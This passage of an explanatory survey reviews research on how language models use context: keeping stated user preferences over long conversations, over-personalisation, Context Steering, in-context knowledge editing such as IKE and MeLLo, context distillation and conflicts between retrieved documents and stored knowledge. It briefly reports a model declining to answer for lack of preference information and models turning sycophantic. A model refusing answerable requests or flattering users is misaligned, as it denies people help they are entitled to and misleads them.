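A profile based on such scores could do harm if a company used it without asking the user. The reranking methods set the target for each category at 100 minus the user's sensitivity percentile. A user who had only asked about recipes would probably rank near the bottom in every category, and the methods would then favour replies near the toxic end of the scale. Diaconescu and colleagues recommend checking inferred profiles with users and keeping any personalisation within wider safety limits.

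## Keeping a user's stated preference in force over a long conversation

Users often state their preferences outright, so systems don't always have to infer them from ratings, as the toxicity profiles did. But a user may mention a preference once, talk about other things for an hour, and still expect the model to act on it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models do so, using a benchmark called PrefEval. In one example, a user who has mentioned disliking jazz later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where jazz venues are an obvious suggestion.

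PrefEval contains 1,000 pairs, each made up of a user preference and a later question, on 20 everyday topics. The researchers chose questions for which an ordinary answer would probably violate the preference. Each preference comes in three forms: one explicit sentence, a short exchange in which the user accepts or rejects some options, and a conversation of 4 to 8 turns in which the user mentions the preference in passing. The researchers separated the preference from the question with up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversations between real people and chatbots. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers, which had to be helpful as well as consistent with the preference. The researchers checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found errors in 5%.

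With explicit preferences and no further help, the accuracy of six models fell from about 80% to below 30% after only five unrelated turns. From 30 turns onwards it was close to zero. The researchers also tested four stronger models on restaurant questions, with and without a reminder:

| | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
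| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder was a single sentence after the question, asking the model to consider the earlier discussion and respect the user's preference. At 10 turns, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 7% to 98%, so the model could find and apply the preference but usually didn't do so without the reminder. At 300 turns (about 103,000 tokens), the reminder helped GPT-4o only a little and didn't help Claude or Gemini, so these models probably had trouble finding the preference.

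### Retrieval, extra preferences and fine-tuning

A reminder doesn't help users much, since anyone who remembers to add one could restate the preference instead. A developer could add a reminder to every message automatically, or use retrieval. In PrefEval, a search program found the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and placed them next to it. This worked best for most models. With ten exchanges, the retrieved text included the preference more often, but the answers didn't improve, possibly because the extra text was distracting.

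The reminder also did better than more elaborate prompting methods, such as having the model criticise and rewrite its own answer. But all these methods had side effects. Models sometimes invented preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about what the user liked.

Adding more preferences to the conversation made Claude 3 Sonnet follow the first one better, even when the others were about unrelated topics. Contradictory preferences helped too, as long as the one being tested came later. Zhao and colleagues guess that several preferences together direct more of the model's attention to preferences in general.

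They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on answers it had given with the reminder, then tested it without the reminder on topics that were not in the training data. It did better than the original model did with retrieval. Training on conversations with 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the question also improved its answers when 70 turns separated them. Fine-tuning is not in-context learning, but here it taught the model to use its context better.

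### Results with newer models

PrefEval's scores are for models from 2024. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied much the same question with 100 invented users and seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5 still followed preferences less well as conversations got longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly. Most of the other models declined less, perhaps because they made little use of the preferences to begin with.

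One comparison held conversation length at about 142,000 tokens and varied the distance between the user's last relevant remark and the question. Scores were lower for the set of conversations that had most of its irrelevant material between the two. At this length, a reminder helped GPT-5 about as much as retrieval did, but at 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped more.

Models also follow style instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models over 50 turns on rules taken from real conversations, such as one requiring every response to be snarky. Average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns with one rule, and by 38% with three rules from the start. It fell by 63% when users added the three rules one at a time, but this figure overstates the forgetting because the first answer had to satisfy only one rule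 and the last had to satisfy all three. Still, once all three rules were in force, models did worse if users had added them one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule.

Replacing an old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to its first-turn level, but it then fell faster than before. This suggests that repeating an instruction from time to time would help, and it might also help with the personas that faded in long conversations.

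### Preferences that change

A preference can also go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct advice but never says so. The benchmark has 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. When a preference has changed, one of the five answer options fits the old preference.

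The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The very low scores are probably due in part to the researchers keeping only questions that five models got wrong without the history. But all 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and when they were wrong, they chose the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

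For two of the newest models, showing only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. So the main problem was working out that the preference had changed, and better retrieval can't fix that if no earlier message states the new preference.

It is less clear how readily a model *should* draw this conclusion. The same researchers followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5% of the events participants had planned substantially changed their related preferences. A model that assumed new preferences after every event would usually be wrong, so it would often do better to ask.

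Models also struggle with preferences that users have never stated. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected daily logs from 42 real people over 28 to 44 days, added synthetic events, and had 54 models predict each person's answers to 100 four-option questions. Average accuracy rose from 34.8% without any information to 47.2% with the full log, and the best model reached 55.0%. When also given a profile and a vague summary of the person's survey answers, GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%. A perfect score may not be possible, because people might not give the same answers twice.

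### Context Steering

A model may take a user's details into account but give them too little weight, or too much. He, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Context Steering*, offer a way to adjust this without training. Their method runs the model twice for every token, once with the user's details $C$ and once without them, and scales the difference. If $z(w \mid C, P)$ is the model's score for the next word $w$ given the details and the request $P$, the new score is

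$$z_\lambda(w) = z(w \mid C, P) + \lambda\,\bigl[z(w \mid C, P) - z(w \mid P)\bigr].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the model responds normally to the details in its prompt. At $\lambda = -1$ the details have no effect, and above 0 they have more effect than usual. Expert steering, a method for fitting replies to toxicity profiles, also scales a difference between two runs.

Suppose a user writes "I am a toddler" and asks about Newton's second law, and that the next word can only be "force" or "push". Without the first sentence, the model scores them 2 and 0. With it, both score 1. The sentence therefore takes 1 from "force" and adds 1 to "push", and $\lambda$ multiplies these shifts:

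| $\lambda$ | Score of "force" | Score of "push" | Probability of "push" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | −2 | 4 | 99.8% |

The last column comes from the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, $e^{z_\lambda(\text{push})} / (e^{z_\lambda(\text{push})} + e^{z_\lambda(\text{force})})$.

In one study, 15 participants each rated 70 film descriptions that Llama 2 had written for fans of a particular genre. They rated descriptions written with a higher $\lambda$ as more personalised (correlation 0.67), but they did not rate accuracy or usefulness. When the model described *Blade Runner 2049*, a serious science fiction film, for a comedy fan, a high $\lambda$ made it present Jared Leto's performance as comic relief.

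The method roughly doubles the computation and needs access to the model's scores. It also does little by itself to keep a preference in force. If a remark from 300 turns ago hardly changes the scores, multiplying that change has little effect. He and colleagues acknowledge that long inputs may be a problem. Somebody also has to separate the user's details from the rest of the prompt, so in a long conversation the system would first have to find the preference.

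### Saved memory as text in the prompt

Some assistants seem to remember users from one conversation to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this can work. The system keeps a record of the user's preferences, expertise and current projects. When a new conversation starts, it retrieves this record and puts it in the system prompt, for example as a line identifying the user as Alice, a senior engineer. When the conversation ends, it writes a summary and updates the record.

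Saved memory outlasts a conversation only because a program keeps putting the text back into the prompt. Doing so places an old preference close to the new question. If the saved text is a summary, the model cannot use details the summary leaves out unless the system can search the original conversations.

PersonaMem, a series of benchmarks, shows both effects. The first version, *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), tested seven kinds of question on more than 180 histories of 20 invented users, and *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) concentrated on preferences that users reveal indirectly. For the third version, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, started from social media activity that Meta had pooled to hide individuals, and used GPT-5.5 to build 200 detailed users from it. They compared GPT-5.5 with each user's full history in the prompt and with a compact memory that a model had written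 and kept updating:

| GPT-5.5 with | Full history | Text memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 417,200 | 5,300 |
| Personalised chatbot replies | 46.6% | 57.7% |
| Tracking changed preferences | 73.1% | 79.7% |
| Finding an old item from a vague description | 48.8% | 6.2% |
| All tasks | 53.4% | 49.4% |

The memory used about an eightieth of the text and did better on broad preferences, but it had lost most of the details needed to find a particular item. Claude Opus 4.8, which searched the history as files, had the best overall score, 53.7%. The overall scores also cover tasks such as ranking posts and summarising messages, so they don't directly measure how well models follow preferences.

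### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

PrefEval's questions all call for the preference, so a model could score very well by mentioning it in every answer. Real users would soon find this irritating. *OP-Bench* (2026) calls the problem over-personalisation and divides it into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement). It was widespread once models had access to saved memories, because the models tended to retrieve and use those memories even when the question didn't need them.

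Some needless mentions are also harmful. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. Information about a user's background can also introduce stereotypes. For instance, when prompts named a group of annotators, some models exaggerated how offensive that group found the posts. A preference about how an assistant talks to its user may be wrong for writing to somebody else. Someone who enjoys jokes and emojis probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026) test this kind of case in *BenchPreS*.

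*PairPref* (2026) tests whether models apply a user's preference only when it is relevant. It uses 1,227 pairs of situations, and in each pair the user has the same preference but it is relevant to only one situation. When eight models wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs. Both replies were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs.

Saved memory affects models differently. On general questions that needed no personal details, Jiang and colleagues scored GPT-5.5's restraint at 85.2% with the full history and 77.9% with text memory. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 75.1% to 78.0%, and on questions where it should have avoided a sensitive event in the user's life, from 38.0% to 60.2%. A summary may leave out some private details, but the model receives the rest every time. *OP-Bench* also tested existing ways of correcting over-personalised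 replies afterwards. They helped only a little and often removed useful personalisation.

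## Replacing a stored fact with examples in the prompt

A new fact in a prompt, such as a change of president, often conflicts with knowledge stored in the model's weights, whereas a user's dislike of jazz does not. Researchers call attempts to change a stored answer "knowledge editing", and most early methods did this by changing the weights.

In an early study, *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) found that up-to-date text in the prompt could displace what GPT-3 had memorised. They tested only GPT-3 and did not study the side effects in depth. Zheng and colleagues studied these a year later with in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which puts the new fact in the prompt together with worked examples of when to use such a fact and when to ignore it.

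### One edited fact and three tests

Zheng and colleagues mainly used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. One record changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The replacements are false so that a model is unlikely to have learned them already. (Whether a model *should* accept a false claim is a separate matter.) Three kinds of prompt test each edit:

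- Efficacy is success on the edited statement itself. After "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the model should now favour "English".
- Generalisation is success on other wordings, such as "Danielle Darrieux, a native".
- Specificity is success on neighbouring facts. After "The native language of Montesquieu is", the model should still favour "French".

Let $o^*$ be the new answer and $o^c$ the old one. On the first two tests, the edit succeeds if $P(o^*) > P(o^c)$, and on the third if $P(o^c) > P(o^*)$. This standard is lenient, because a model can assign "English" a higher probability than "French" and still assign some third word a higher probability than both.

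### Building the prompt

The simplest edit is to state the new fact and then ask the question. IKE adds up to 32 demonstrations about other edited facts, each in the form "New Fact: … Prompt: …". There are three types, shown here with invented examples:

> **Copy.** New Fact: The mother tongue of Victor Hugo is Spanish. Prompt: The mother tongue of Victor Hugo is Spanish
>
> **Update.** New Fact: The mother tongue of Victor Hugo is Spanish. Prompt: Victor Hugo grew up speaking Spanish
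>
> **Retain.** New Fact: The mother tongue of Victor Hugo is Spanish. Prompt: The native language of Claude Monet is French
>
> **The actual edit.** New Fact: The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. Prompt: Danielle Darrieux, a native

The labels in bold are not part of the prompt. A copy example repeats the new fact, an update example applies it to a reworded question, and a retain example gives the ordinary answer to a question that the new fact doesn't affect. Zheng and colleagues used the three types in a ratio of 1:3:4, so a prompt with 32 examples has 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain examples.

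Dense retrieval picks the demonstrations, as in the work on safer chatbot replies. The retriever compares whole records, including their old and new answers, and the closest match goes last, next to the question. The model answers from $P(y \mid x, f, C)$, where $f$ is the new fact and $C$ is the set of demonstrations.

### Results on CounterFact

Zheng and colleagues compared IKE with three methods that change weights. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact. MEND uses a second network, trained in advance, to turn the fine-tuning update into a more targeted one. ROME finds the layer in which the model seems to recall the fact and writes the new association into that layer's weights. Its source is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which also introduced CounterFact. These are the results for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights:

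| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| New fact alone in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| IKE, 32 examples | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. For IKE it is

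$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{100} + \dfrac{1}{95.2} + \dfrac{1}{77.0}} \approx 89.6.$$

IKE's ordinary average would be 90.7, so the choice of mean hardly matters for it. The choice matters a great deal for fine-tuning, whose ordinary average is 69.4 and harmonic mean is 28.7. One very low score pulls the harmonic mean down, and a method that wrongly makes "English" the answer for many people in France deserves a low score.

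Stating the new fact alone changed the answer in 99.7% of cases, but it also changed answers about other people. Adding demonstrations roughly doubled specificity, from 37.9 to 77.0, fairly close to the unedited model's 83.2. IKE therefore came within two points of ROME overall without changing the weights.

IKE also worked on OPT-175B, a model too large for the researchers to edit with ROME. It scored 94.1 overall, compared with 58.1 when the prompt contained only the new fact. Its specificity was 85.1, compared with 86.9 with no edit. Across the five models tested, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion weights, larger ones generally did better.

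Zheng and colleagues also claim that IKE beats ROME by 30 points in specificity. That gap doesn't appear in the table because it comes from a different measure, the average margin by which the model favours the old answer on neighbouring questions. The margin was 5.0 points with ROME and 35.2 with IKE, but it was 7.4 in the unedited model, so ROME changed it less. IKE made the model much more confident of the old answers, which isn't quite the same as leaving them unchanged.

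The retrieved examples may explain this. In CounterFact, the correct answer to a neighbouring question is always the edited fact's old answer, here "French". A retriever that looks for similar records will tend to find others that change someone's mother tongue from French, and their retain examples also end in "French". Part of IKE's specificity score may therefore come from examples that contain the answer.

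A second test of side effects, which doesn't have this weakness, keeps the person and changes the question, for instance from Darrieux's mother tongue to her place of birth. The edit fails if the probability of "English" after the edited question is less than 1.1 times its average probability after the other questions. ROME failed in 24.1% of cases, IKE in 1.7% and a prompt with only the new fact in 1.0%. So ROME was much more likely than the two prompt methods to attach the new answer to the person in general.

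### What each kind of example does

Zheng and colleagues tested what the demonstrations contribute by removing one type at a time, choosing examples at random, and using fewer of them. Efficacy stayed at 99.6 or higher in every test.

| GPT-J with | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKE | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| No copy examples | 96.9 | 73.9 | 88.6 |
| No update examples | 73.8 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
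| No retain examples | 99.8 | 11.5 | 28.0 |
| Randomly chosen examples | 95.8 | 45.0 | 70.3 |
| Only 4 examples | 83.5 | 67.5 | 81.5 |

Copy examples are nearly useless, since the model can already repeat a sentence from its prompt. Update examples extend the edit to other wordings but reduce specificity somewhat. Retain examples contribute most to limiting the edit. Without them, specificity fell from 77.0 to 11.5, far below the 37.9 measured when the prompt contained the new fact and no examples. When a prompt has only copy and update examples, every example ends with the new fact's answer, and GPT-J apparently learned to give that answer to any question.

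Choosing the examples at random instead of by similarity lowered specificity by 32 points. This fits the suspicion that similar examples reveal answers, but they could also just be better at showing where an edit should stop, and the ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. Shuffling the examples made almost no difference.

The main experiments used short facts in a uniform format. In 100 further cases, the researchers replaced the one-line fact with a longer Wikipedia passage, altered to contain the new answer. IKE scored 75 on the edited questions and 73 on neighbouring ones, compared with 65 and 64 for the passage alone. The examples improved scores less than they had with one-line facts.

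### The old fact is still there

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often each method made the model "forget" the original fact, meaning that the old answer lost more than half of its probability. The forgetting rate was 99.3% for ROME, 94.1% for fine-tuning, 64.1% for the new fact alone and 50.5% for IKE.

The term is a little misleading, because an edit is supposed to make the old answer less likely, and a high rate is not a fault when the edit corrects a plain error. For the prompt methods, the figure also applies only while the edit is in the prompt. The weights still hold the old fact, so deleting the text brings the old answer back. To undo a ROME edit, a developer would have to restore a saved copy of the weights or edit them again.

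An old fact is worth keeping if it was once true. Somebody who updates a model to say that Joe Biden is the American president still wants the right answer for 2017. The researchers tested this by adding dated facts one after another, such as Obama in 2010, Trump in 2017 and Biden in 2021, and then asking about the earliest date. With IKE, the model kept 88.0% of the probability it had given the first answer when that fact was first added, compared with 0.08% with ROME. But IKE's task was easy, because all the dated facts were still in the prompt and the model only had to find the right one.

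### Training a retriever to choose the examples

IKE gives every edit the same mix of examples, although some facts are much harder to override than others. Too many retain examples can also push the model back to its stored answer on the edited question. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (Nafee, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a small network to rank the retain examples and drop the less useful ones. The system, DR-IKE, leaves the language model unchanged.

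The network learns by reinforcement. It adds a retain example to the prompt, the language model answers the edited question, and the network receives +1 if the model gives the new answer and −1 otherwise. If an added example turns a right answer into a wrong one, the system raises the threshold that later examples must pass.

Nothing in this reward protects unrelated facts, and the results with Llama 3.1 8B show it:

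| | Edited question | Other wordings | Unrelated facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 76% | 67% | 76% | 72.7 |
| DR-IKE | 89% | 81% | 66% | 77.5 |
| Top half of the ranking | 86% | 71% | 78% | 77.9 |

DR-IKE increased edit success and cut the time per edit from 6.5 to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy on unrelated facts fell by ten points. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model that the researchers could reach only through prompts, edit success rose from 69% to 91%, while accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 57% to 46%. These figures seem to contradict the claim in the paper's summary that the method preserves this accuracy.

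The last row of the table shows a simpler version that always keeps the better half of the ranked examples. Its harmonic mean works out at 77.9, the same as the full system's. With Qwen 2.5 7B it scored slightly higher than the full system, 79.5 to 77.9. The tests had only 100 cases, so a gap this small could easily be chance, but the results give little reason to prefer the adaptive threshold except for speed.

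Several of the same researchers tried to repair the problem a year later. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present MO-IKE, which chooses among all three types of example, decides their order and decides when to stop. Its reward is

$$r = R - \lambda_{1} C_{\text{paraphrase}} - \lambda_{2} C_{\text{retain}},$$

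where $R$ is 1 if the edit succeeds and 0 otherwise. Each $C$ is 1 if the model fails the corresponding test, and the two $\lambda$s set the penalties. If both are 0.5, a prompt that passes all three tests earns 1, while one that makes the edit but spoils a neighbouring fact earns 0.5. The retriever can no longer get full marks by throwing out the retain examples.

With Llama 3.2 3B on CounterFact, Wang and colleagues report:

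| | Edited question | Other wordings | Unrelated facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 63.9 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0% | 77.0% | 34.7% | 54.9 |
| MO-IKE | 92.0% | 79.0% | 57.7% | 73.5 |

Removing both penalties barely changed edit success, which was 91.3%, but reduced retention to 50.0%. A retriever trained with Llama worked just as well with Mistral 7B, so it had probably learned something general about which examples help.

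The size of the gain over DR-IKE is doubtful, though, because Nafee and colleagues had tested DR-IKE with Llama 3.2 3B and found 61% retention, not 34.7%. Against that figure, MO-IKE has no advantage on unrelated facts. Its advantage over the original IKE is a safer claim. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that retention of around 60% is low, and they attribute this to the limits of in-context learning.

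### Whether an edit reaches its consequences

A fact rarely stands alone. If the prime minister changes, so does the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?", although that question is neither a rewording of the edited fact nor unrelated to it. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built a benchmark of such questions. Each rests on a chain of two to four facts, in which the answer to one fact is the subject of the next:

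$$\text{United Kingdom} \xrightarrow{\text{head of government}} \text{Rishi Sunak} \xrightarrow{\text{spouse}} \text{Akshata Murty}.$$

Each link in a chain is called a "hop". One part of the benchmark has 9,218 chains with made-up changes, and another has 1,868 with real changes between 2021 and 2023. In one made-up case, James Watt created the film *WALL-E*, and his employer, the University of Glasgow, has its headquarters in Beijing. The headquarters of the creator's employer therefore change from Emeryville, California, to Beijing.

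Editing the weights failed badly on multi-hop questions. Before any edit, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions in the made-up set correctly. After ROME edited the facts, the model could recall every separate link in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions. Letting it reason step by step raised this to 19.9%. Without such reasoning, MEND and MEMIT, a successor to ROME for large numbers of edits, reached at most 8.0%. The scoring was generous, since a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of its three wordings correctly.

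One likely cause is that ROME ties the new answer to a particular way of retrieving it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* notes that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. A longer question may retrieve the fact in yet another way, whereas a sentence in the prompt is available at every step.

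There is some evidence that putting a new fact in the prompt helps. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether related facts change along with an edited one. A simple in-context edit, which put the new fact after a phrase such as "Imagine that", had the best results of all the methods. But when Nafee and colleagues later tried the same approach on CounterFact with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored only 43.4 overall.

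An edit scores lower on CounterFact if it changes unrelated facts, and lower on the ripple-effects benchmark if it fails to update related ones. IKE's retain examples could even lower its score on the latter, because a question about the prime minister's wife looks at first like a question about something else. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the hardest kind of ripple effect. If an edit gives somebody a new mother, for instance, the model should also infer who that person's new siblings are.

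Zhong and colleagues had their own remedy, MeLLo, which keeps the edits in a separate store and has the model work through a question in parts. For the question about the prime minister's spouse, it would go roughly like this:

1. The model asks itself who the British prime minister is and tentatively answers "Boris Johnson".
2. A search of the store finds the edit that names Rishi Sunak. The two conflict, so the model adopts "Rishi Sunak".
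3. The model asks who is married to Rishi Sunak. No stored edit contradicts its answer, so it keeps it.

MeLLo beat the weight-editing methods by a wide margin and needed no training, so it also worked with GPT-3.5. Splitting the question matters for the search as well, because the original question mentions neither Johnson nor Sunak.

In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in this way. They first fine-tuned the models on written-out reasoning from edited facts to answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The models learn how to use edits, but a search still has to find the edits themselves and add them to the prompt. On the MQuAKE measure that they treat as a sign of multi-hop reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 92.0% with their method, 65.4% with IKE and 60.4% with ROME.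 The training data included 2,000 entries from MQuAKE, so the model had at least seen questions of this kind before.

Reasoning from an edit can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, Llama 3 8B kept only 73.1% of its unrelated answers with the new method and 100% with IKE. But Nafee and colleagues report a retention rate of 49% for IKE on zsRE, and Wang and colleagues report 19%. The models differ, but hardly enough to explain such a range, so the three groups must be testing retention in different ways, and side effects can be meaningfully compared only within one paper.

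### Supplying the edit every time, or making it permanent

IKE's edits take up a lot of space in the prompt and have to be included again in every new one. Zheng and colleagues used 32 examples with models that had a 2,048-token context window, but had to use 16 with GPT-2 XL, which had a 1,024-token window. Current models have far larger windows, but a company with thousands of corrections still wouldn't want to put them all before every question.

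The usual solution is to store the edits outside the model and retrieve only those relevant to the question, much as assistants do with saved memories. This handles large numbers of edits better than ROME does. When Fu and colleagues applied a full benchmark of CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, edit success was 90.4% with IKE and 64.4% with ROME. Making ten edits also took over 100 times as long with ROME as with IKE. However, if the search misses the relevant edit, the model gives the old answer, and the user has no way of noticing.

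Context distillation removes the need for the text by training its effect into the weights. The aim is to find a weight change $\Delta\theta$ for which

$$P_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(y \mid x) \approx P_{\theta}(y \mid x, C),$$

so that the model without the prompt behaves as it used to behave with it. The original model, with the context $C$, acts as the teacher. A copy that doesn't get $C$ is the student. Training minimises

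$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, C)\,\big\|\,P_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, tried this on 34 CounterFact edits with an instruction-tuned model of 11 billion weights. The prompt stated the new fact, told the model not to change unrelated ones and gave examples with explanations. It raised success on other wordings of the edited fact from 34% to 73% but lowered it on neighbouring facts from 80% to 58%. After distillation, which trained the model to answer the same way without the prompt, it scored 79% on other wordings and 48% on neighbouring facts. The distilled model learns from the prompted model's answers, so it can't be expected to preserve neighbouring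 facts better than the prompted model does. A better prompt or a stronger model should help it do so. GPT-3, given the same prompt, scored 75% on neighbouring facts.

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, asked whether distilled knowledge also reaches its consequences. They took one-sentence definitions of things the models had never met, had a language model write five continuations of each, and trained the student to predict those continuations as if it had read the definition. In their simpler test, a model that has learned that *Dracula* is a horror series should complete "Dracula makes me" with "scared". For GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, accuracy on such questions was:

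| | Inferences from the definition | Questions about other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 65.9% | 32.5% |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | 34.1% |

Distillation did even better than the prompt here, possibly because GPT-3.5 added information that wasn't in the definition. With continuations that GPT-Neo had written itself, the figure was 61.8%. On real sentences from Wikipedia, the prompt did clearly better. It lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 31.0 to 21.9, while distillation lowered it to 25.3, a little under two thirds of the prompt's reduction.

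Distillation did much worse at replacing facts than at adding them. On 150 CounterFact edits, it changed 79.3% of the answers in GPT-2 XL but cut the model's score on a stricter version of the neighbouring-facts test from 53.7% to 22.8%. Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect that blatantly false statements do more damage than true statements about something new. If they are right, CounterFact makes permanent edits look more harmful than ordinary updates would be.

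A distilled edit also can't be undone by deleting a line from the prompt. Further training can overwrite it, though not always completely. Snell and colleagues taught a model to link numbers with tasks, then shuffled the numbers and distilled the new links. When the inputs for each number came from only one task, the model largely ignored the number and inferred the task from the type of input. Mixing inputs from all the tasks mostly solved this, but accuracy on the new links was still 70%, compared with 81% for the teacher, which had the instructions in its prompt.

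## When a document contradicts what the model has learned

In tests of IKE, researchers deliberately put a false fact in the prompt. In ordinary use, the conflicting text is more often a document found by a search tool, and nobody has checked whether the document or the model is right. Two well-known studies seem to disagree about which answer the model gives.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered that the US had fought Germany. They mainly used T5, an older Google model, which they had fine-tuned to answer from a passage. A version trained on a standard set of general questions kept the original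 answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They had each model answer questions from memory, then had ChatGPT write fluent passages in support of different answers. One passage made Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and gave it a royal palace and numerous museums. The researchers measured how often a model kept its stored answer with the memorisation ratio,

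$$M_R = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c},$$

where $f_m$ counts stored answers and $f_c$ counts answers taken from the passage. With two false passages in the prompt and nothing to support the stored answer, the ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and between 1.7% and 15.8% across eight models.

The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because T5 often gave a third answer, which Xie's ratio leaves out. By that ratio, the T5 version trained on general questions scored 29.5% on questions from its training data, still far above ChatGPT's 3.7%.

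### Leftover clues and earlier training

How the researchers made the false passages explains much of the difference. Xie and colleagues also tried swapping names, as Longpre and colleagues had done, and the same models then mostly kept their stored answers. One altered text called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", as the rest of the sentence suggests. A passage written from scratch contains no such clues.

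T5's training probably mattered too. Its training passages came from a search program, and some didn't contain the answer, so T5 could do better by sometimes ignoring the passage. Longpre and colleagues found that the worse the search program used in training, the more often the model later kept its stored answer. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised accuracy on unaltered news questions by 4.4 points. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model trained with many passages per question rarely answered from memory, with a ratio below 3.6% on one set of questions and below 8.5% on another.

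Models are harder to move when the prompt also contains a passage that supports their stored answer. These are the memorisation ratios from Xie and colleagues for different mixtures:

| Passages in the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 false | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 2 false, 1 supporting | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 false, 1 supporting | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 false, 2 supporting | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 1 false, 2 supporting | 86.2% | 91.0% |

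The researchers call this a strong confirmation bias. The term fits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which followed the false passage more than half the time when given one passage supporting its stored answer and one false passage. Some preference for the stored answer is also reasonable, since the model's own memory can break the tie between two conflicting passages. The order of the passages also matters. Given one of each, Llama 2 7B kept its stored answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when the false one did.

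Even an irrelevant document can stop a model from using what it learned in training. When the prompt contained one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT gave its stored answer only 9.8% of the time and mostly chose "uncertain". Llama 2 7B gave an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time.

### A bare false statement and five newer models

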